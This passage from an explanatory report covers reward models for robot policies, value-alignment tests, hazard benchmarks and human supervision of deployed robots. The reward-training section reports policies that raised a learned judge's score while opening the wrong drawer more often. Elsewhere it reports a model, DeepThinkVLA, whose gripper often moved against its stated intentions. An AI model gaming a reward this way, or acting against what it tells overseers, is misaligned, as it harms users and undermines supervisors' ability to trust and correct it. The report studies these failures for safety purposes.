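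Final scores were much more reliable. The run to which GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest final score was the most complete run of its task at least three-quarters of the time, compared with less than half the time for a random choice. RoboReward's final scores were also a good guide to which runs were completed. These judges are therefore useful for selecting recordings but weak at rewarding or criticising each moment of a run.

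None of the 27 had a way to report that the camera didn't show enough to judge. If a camera covers only the person's end of the desk, the judge will still score the delivery, even though the laptop is out of view.

### Training a policy on a flawed reward

A judge has to be more reliable for reinforcement learning than for filtering, because the policy changes in whatever way raises the judge's score. In one example from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a nut-assembly policy collected more and more predicted reward without ever completing the task. Developers can spot that failure by checking the success rate, but *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured a failure that a rising success rate conceals.

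The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers trained policies in simulation with different rewards, then tested them on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row of results.

| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
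| True task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with other objects reset | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer's scores improved the success rate but nearly tripled wrong-drawer failures. RoboReward 8B had a similar effect in simulation. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have found both judges acceptable.

Robometer's overall accuracy was little help in spotting this problem either. The area under its ROC curve was 0.85 for distinguishing successes from all failures, but only 0.54 for distinguishing successes from wrong-drawer failures, which is close to guessing. In most failures the robot achieved very little, and these were easy to recognise. Lee and colleagues found in simulation that more accurate reward models generally produced better policies, but an average over all failures can hide poor accuracy on the kind of failure that training will encourage.

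The mathematics explains why. Under the same training goal as in direct preference optimisation, with r as the reward and α as the penalty for moving away from the initial policy, the best policy changes the probability of each run τ according to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r(τ)/α).

In an invented example, a judge gives a score of 0.6 to any coffee delivery and 0.2 to a run without one. The table shows how often each outcome occurs before training and under two values of α.

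| Outcome | Before training | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered around the laptop | 20% | 31% | 55% |
| Delivered over the laptop | 15% | 23% | 41% |
| Not delivered | 65% | 45% | 3% |

With the weaker penalty, α = 0.1, the share of runs that deliver the coffee rises from 35% to 97%, but deliveries over the laptop also nearly triple. This can happen even if the judge scores the route over the laptop below a better route, as long as it scores it above the average run.

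Luo and colleagues turn this into a check that developers can make before training. The developers run the initial policy, label each type of outcome, and see whether the bad outcome scores higher on average than the runs it could replace. The check correctly predicted whether training would increase wrong-object failures in all nine of the team's studies, and the team made seven of the predictions in advance. In a cube-stacking task, the team predicted that these failures would increase in one of three arrangements. The robot's rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The check took 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for one round of training.

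The repair in the last row of the drawer table works in simulation. After each run, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started, and Robometer scores the new images. A robot that opened the wrong drawer then gets no credit for it. The repair wouldn't protect the laptop, because carrying coffee over a laptop doesn't move it, so the new images would look the same. The check would still help if somebody thought to label deliveries over the laptop as a separate outcome.

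### Certifying a reward with a few questions

Recorded runs test a robot only in the situations that occurred. If the robot has an explicit reward, a tester can also query the reward directly. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare this to a driving test and look for the smallest set of questions that would show whether a robot shares a person's values.

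A two-feature example shows how a short test can work. Suppose the person's reward is −1 for each metre of travel and a further −3 for each metre above the laptop, and the robot has learned weights of −a and −b for the same two features. On each of five desks, the straight route passes over 0.4 m of laptop, and a detour avoids it. The person will accept up to 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 m of extra travel to avoid the laptop.

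| Extra length of detour | Person's choice | Robot agrees if |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | Detour | b > 0.5a |
| 0.4 m | Detour | b > a |
| 1.0 m | Detour | b > 2.5a |
| 1.6 m | Straight | b < 4a |
| 2.4 m | Straight | b < 6a |

The tester needs to ask only about the third and fourth desks. If b is more than 2.5a and less than 4a, then a must be positive, and the other three conditions follow. The tester can therefore certify the robot's choices on all five desks from two answers, without learning its exact weights.

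Passing the test doesn't certify a robot on every desk. A robot with b = 3.8a passes but would take a 1.4 m detour where the person would go straight. Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can cover infinitely many environments.

The test also depends on the person and the robot using the same features, so a robot with no feature for phones could pass it and still carry coffee over one. Brown and colleagues' exact results assume a rational robot, one that always chooses the best action under its reward. For other cases they offer approximate tests, which they tried in grid worlds and a driving task.

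A VLA has no a or b to check, so a tester would have to observe its choices. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) notes that checking a policy in every possible state takes substantial resources and is often impossible. Asking the VLA what it intends is not a reliable alternative, because DeepThinkVLA's gripper often moved against its stated intention. For now, this kind of certificate is better suited to robots with short, readable reward functions than to robots that run on large policies.

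### Recognising a hazard and avoiding it

Benchmarks of semantic safety test whether a model recognises hazards like Sinha and colleagues' blanket on a space heater. The best-known series is ASIMOV, from Google DeepMind. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced it, along with "constitutions", written rules meant to improve a robot's judgement. The original benchmark consists of questions about text and images. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the score is the share of the model's yes-or-no safety judgements that agree with people's.

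ASIMOV-2.0 is harder. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes better coverage of real injury reports, new generated videos, and tasks in which the model must respect physical constraints. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in service, reports that every major model tested broke such constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. The models it names are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. Another version, ASIMOV-Agentic, accompanied Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *ARC* calls it necessary but insufficient, because it tests the model without certifying the whole system or establishing what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

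A correct answer to a safety question shows that the model can recognise a hazard when someone asks about it. To avoid the hazard, the robot also has to notice it unprompted, plan around it and carry out the plan. If it notices 95% of hazards, plans correctly for 90% of those and executes 85% of those plans safely, it avoids about 73% of all hazards.

Only tests of motion can measure the last step. Questions about microwaves, for example, would not have revealed how rarely GR00T opened the microwave door without damage in Balaji and colleagues' simulator. A more informative benchmark would present each hazard first as a question and then as a task, and measure how often a robot that answers correctly also moves safely.

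## Human supervision of robots in service

Companies that put robots with learned control policies to work for paying customers keep people on call to help the robots. Typically, a remote specialist sees through the robot's cameras, takes control when the robot gets stuck or does poor work, and then hands control back. The company adds recordings of these takeovers to its training data.

### Laundromats, warehouses and homes

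In February, Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two companies that use its models. Weave's robots fold laundry in businesses around San Francisco, and its remote specialists step in when a fold would not be presentable. Weave found that adding its own data to the pre-training of π0.6 cut interventions per load by 50% and consecutive missed grasps (two or more in a row) by 42%. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses, and Ultra reports that one worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy.

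These are the companies' own figures, published by their supplier, and Weave doesn't state how many loads it measured. Weave's comparison still suggests that data from a workplace can reduce how often people have to step in there.

Robots in homes need more help. Tau Robotics began sending humanoids to clean homes in San Francisco in late 2026, at $30 an hour. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes technicians in virtual-reality goggles who supervise the robots' AI and step in when it gets stuck. But Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS that people mostly direct where the robots vacuum. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that Tau usually sends two robots per visit and that a person operates each one with help from AI. That arrangement is closer to assisted teleoperation than to supervision.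 Koch hopes to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in 2027 and to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029. If each cleaning took three hours and still needed two operators, 1,000 cleanings a week would require 150 operators working 40 hours each.

The company 1X sells a humanoid called NEO, which works alone by default. According to smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the first owners' robots will be able to do only basic chores by themselves. For anything harder, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee controls the robot remotely. Outside these sessions, the owner may be the only person who can notice a mistake. In an early press trial, a person controlled NEO throughout, and it took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. According to 1X's *NEO Factory*, customers reserved 10,000 robots in five days.

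### What an autonomy percentage measures

Weave defines autonomy as a share of total time:

autonomy = 1 − (time under human control / total time).

Ultra doesn't define its 96.4% figure. If it means the same thing, a person controlled the robot for 3.6% of the shift, or about 17 minutes in eight hours. That could be one long intervention or about 200 five-second takeovers, roughly one every two minutes, which would leave the supervisor little time for anything else. The figure omits time spent watching without touching the controls, and it depends on what counts as control. For example, a Tau robot that vacuums by itself after a technician has chosen the spot could count as autonomous or not.

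The most serious omission is any deviation that nobody noticed. The number of interventions depends on how often the robot goes wrong and how often the supervisor notices, so a less attentive supervisor makes the robot look more autonomous. The table shows an invented example in which a company installs a slightly better model and the supervisor starts to become less attentive.

| In one shift | Old model | New model |
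|---|---|---|
| Deviations from what the customer wants | 40 | 36 |
| Share that the supervisor notices | 75% | 50% |
| Interventions | 30 | 18 |
| Deviations that nobody corrects | 10 | 18 |

Interventions fall by 40%, but the customer experiences almost twice as many uncorrected deviations. Developers can also carry the error into the next model if they treat every stretch without a takeover as good behaviour. For example, a robot that carried coffee over a laptop while its supervisor was looking away would learn to do it again.

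A company can estimate what its supervisors miss by reviewing a random sample of runs in which nobody intervened. If reviewers check 300 such runs and find no deviations, the true deviation rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce a sample with no deviations only about 5% of the time. This works better in a warehouse than in a home, because a warehouse reviewer can compare the parcel with the order. A reviewer watching a video of a customer's kitchen doesn't know what the customer minds, so the company would also have to ask.

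### How many robots one person can help

Suppose each robot needs help 3.6% of the time. Dividing 1 by 0.036 gives 27.8, which suggests that one person could look after 27 robots. But robots don't take turns needing help. If their needs are independent, the chance that exactly k of n robots need help at a given moment is

C(n, k) × 0.036ᵏ × 0.964ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k robots from n. With 10 robots, the chance that none needs help is 69% and the chance that exactly one does is 26%, so two or more need help about 5% of the time. The table gives the chance that more robots need help than there are people to help them.

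| Robots | Supervisors | Average demand on each supervisor's time | More robots need help than there are supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 36% | 5% |
| 27 | 1 | 97% | 25% |
| 27 | 2 | 49% | 7% |
| 100 | 7 | 51% | 3% |

Large teams are more efficient, because seven people sharing 100 robots cover about 14 each and still do better than one person with 10.

These figures are optimistic for a busy supervisor, because robots stay stuck while they wait for help, and others join the queue. In a standard queueing model, where the time between requests and the time each request takes vary at random, one person serving 27 robots would have an average of three waiting. With 10 robots, the average would be about 0.2. The assumption that robots need help independently of one another is also doubtful. A faulty software update or a delivery of unfamiliar packaging could leave many robots needing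 help at once, and a staffing plan based on averages would fail in such cases.

### Deciding which robot gets help

When several robots are waiting for help, someone has to choose which to help first. In the simplest case, one person answers requests that all take equally long. According to *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the best order then runs from the request for which delay is most harmful to the one for which it is least harmful, a result from 1956 known as Smith's rule. Suppose three robots each need one minute of help, and each adds a penalty of 5, 2 or 1 points respectively for every minute until it has been helped. Helping them in that order gives a total penalty of 5 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 12 points, while the reverse order gives 20.

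Real fleets are harder to schedule because a robot's situation changes while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* describes three approaches from earlier research:

- Dahiya and colleagues (2022) treat each robot as a process that keeps changing whether or not anyone attends to it, known as a restless bandit. Under certain conditions, each robot can have an index for how valuable attention would be at that moment, and the operator helps the robot with the highest.
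- Cai and colleagues (2022) schedule help in advance for robots that could finish alone but would be faster with a person. This requires knowing how long each task takes.
- Costen and colleagues (2024) have robots bid for help. The system balances the immediate benefit against what it could learn about how well each operator performs.

The paper's own model, which covers AI agents in general, adds the possibility that an agent finds the answer while it waits and no longer needs the person.

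Another option is to divide the work between people. *HELP* (2026) describes a system in which two people supervise twelve robots during training. A teleoperator only controls robots remotely, while a floor operator watches them on site, resets objects and uses a portable keyboard to flag robots for takeover. A predictive model can also flag robots. The division is meant to avoid the loss of efficiency when people keep switching tasks. Six robots per person is well below the limit from the calculation above, but robots in training fail more often and someone has to reset the objects.

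There is less evidence about larger fleets. *HECTOR* (2026), which proposes a supervision system for mixed fleets of ground and aerial robots, observes that most research assumes either full autonomy or very small human–robot teams. Scheduling also helps only with needs that have been detected. A robot that doesn't recognize the risk of carrying coffee over a laptop won't request help, so it never enters the queue.

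### The supervisor's attention and reaction time

People are poor at watching for rare events. In an experiment that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer for two hours and had to report when it made an unusually long jump. They missed about one in six of these jumps in the first half hour and about one in four after that. As a robot improves, its errors become rarer, so its supervisor's job becomes more like the task in this experiment.

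After noticing a problem, a supervisor still needs time to take control. In a driving-simulator study published in 2017, Eriksson and Stanton found that 26 people took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control from an automated car when asked to do so in non-urgent conditions. A humanoid's operator may need longer if they first have to match the robot's posture, as operators did in the ROVE experiments.

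Network delay adds to the supervisor's reaction time. If an arm moves at 25 cm a second, the supervisor takes one second to react and the connection adds 0.2 seconds, the arm travels 30 cm before it responds. Longer delays also change how people work. Sheridan and Ferrell found in the 1960s that operators controlling a remote arm with a delay of a second or more made a small movement, waited to see the result and then made another. *MoRoCo* (2025) points out that systems for supervising fleets typically assume a reliable connection, which many workplaces don't have.

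Supervisors may also trust a robot too much to intervene. In 2016, Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, then filled the building with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in, although half had just seen it navigate badly. People in an emergency differ from trained staff at a screen, and none of these experiments involved supervising a VLA, so the numbers don't transfer directly. But there is little reason to expect remote specialists to be free of the same weaknesses in attention and judgement.

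### Motion that shows the goal early

A supervisor has more time to act if the robot's movement reveals early where it is going. Sinha and colleagues distinguish legible motion, which lets an observer infer the robot's goal as early as possible, from predictable motion, which matches what an observer expects when they already know the goal.

The Boltzmann choice model can show the difference. In an invented example, a robot could put a cup on a coaster or on a closed laptop. Both are 1 m ahead, the coaster 20 cm to the left and the laptop 20 cm to the right. If an observer considers the two equally likely at first and expects the robot to prefer short paths, then after seeing the cup reach position Q,

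P(coaster) = σ(β [distance from Q to laptop − distance from Q to coaster]),

where σ is the logistic function from the section on comparisons. The table uses β = 20 per metre and compares a direct path to the coaster with one that swings left early.

| Distance moved forward | P(coaster), direct path | P(coaster), early swing |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 63% | 88% |
| 50 cm | 81% | 97% |

The early swing makes the path about 6% longer. At 25 cm a second, it lets the observer reach 88% confidence about a second sooner, which is as long as the reaction time assumed above. But a person who already knew the cup was going to the coaster might find the swing odd, so legible motion can be less predictable.

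Most large robot models learn to complete tasks efficiently, without training on how their motion looks to people. Sinha and colleagues consider it an open question whether such models can produce legible motion, either through training or through steering during a run. They suggest that robots could also explain their planned actions in words or video. That would help only if the robot's actions follow its explanations, and DeepThinkVLA's actions often did not.

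### Remote staff inside the home

A remote specialist needs to see the room to supervise a robot well, and much of what they see is private. Tau's robots record video that the company uses to train its AI. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, warned in the CBS report that the cameras could capture receipts and bills. Koch replied that Tau has "full control" over the data because it built the cameras, network and computers itself. That control may help keep outsiders from getting the recordings, but it doesn't limit what Tau's own technicians see.

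1X has put more restrictions on its staff. An expert can connect to NEO only at a time the owner has booked and after the owner approves the connection by voice or phone. Lights on the robot's head change colour while a person is in control. 1X also promises to blur people in the video, let owners mark rooms as off limits, and make data sharing optional. But smartmania.cz notes that blurring a face doesn't hide letters on a table, and that the robot can't clean a room it isn't allowed to enter. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that the expert can hear as well as see through the robot, and that critics worry about hackers. Sinha and colleagues cite an earlier privacy breach involving a household robot, a Roomba vacuum cleaner that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020.

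Protecting privacy can make supervision worse. If the software blurs people completely, the specialist supervising the robot can't see someone frown or point at a laptop. A better filter might hide the text on the screen but leave the laptop's outline visible.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies in full from 20 January 2027. Until then, the older Machinery Directive remains in force. The new regulation has several requirements that bear on human supervision:

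- *Correction:* it must be possible at all times to correct a machine with self-evolving behaviour in order to keep it safe. The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space.
- *Remote supervision:* where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must alert its supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention. The supervisor may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position and state, and must be able to see its movements and working area. If the supervisory function is inactive, the machine must not be able to operate.
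- *Lost connection:* a remote-controlled mobile machine must stop automatically if it receives no validation signal within a set time.
- *The supervisor's workload:* designers must take account of the need to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate what it is going to do and why.

The regulation defines remote supervision as "non permanent surveillance", so the supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously. This is sensible given the evidence on vigilance, but the supervisor then depends on alerts from monitors that mostly check for task failures. The regulation covers property "where appropriate", which could include a laptop damaged by a spill, but it doesn't require a robot to follow its owner's unstated wishes.

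It may not cover every home robot either. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment directives. The exclusion doesn't mention humanoids, so whether a home humanoid is covered depends on whether it counts as such an appliance.

The EU's AI Act would have added its own requirements for high-risk systems, including requirements for human oversight. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) stopped those requirements from applying directly to machinery. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety organisation, explains that manufacturers should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The amendment did not change the Machinery Regulation's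 own application date of January 2027.

European trade unions object to the gap. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, they argue that manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. Their objection is strongest in areas such as data governance, for which they find no equivalent in the Machinery Regulation. It is weaker for human oversight, because the duties to keep machines correctable and to alert supervisors will apply from January 2027 whatever the Commission does next.
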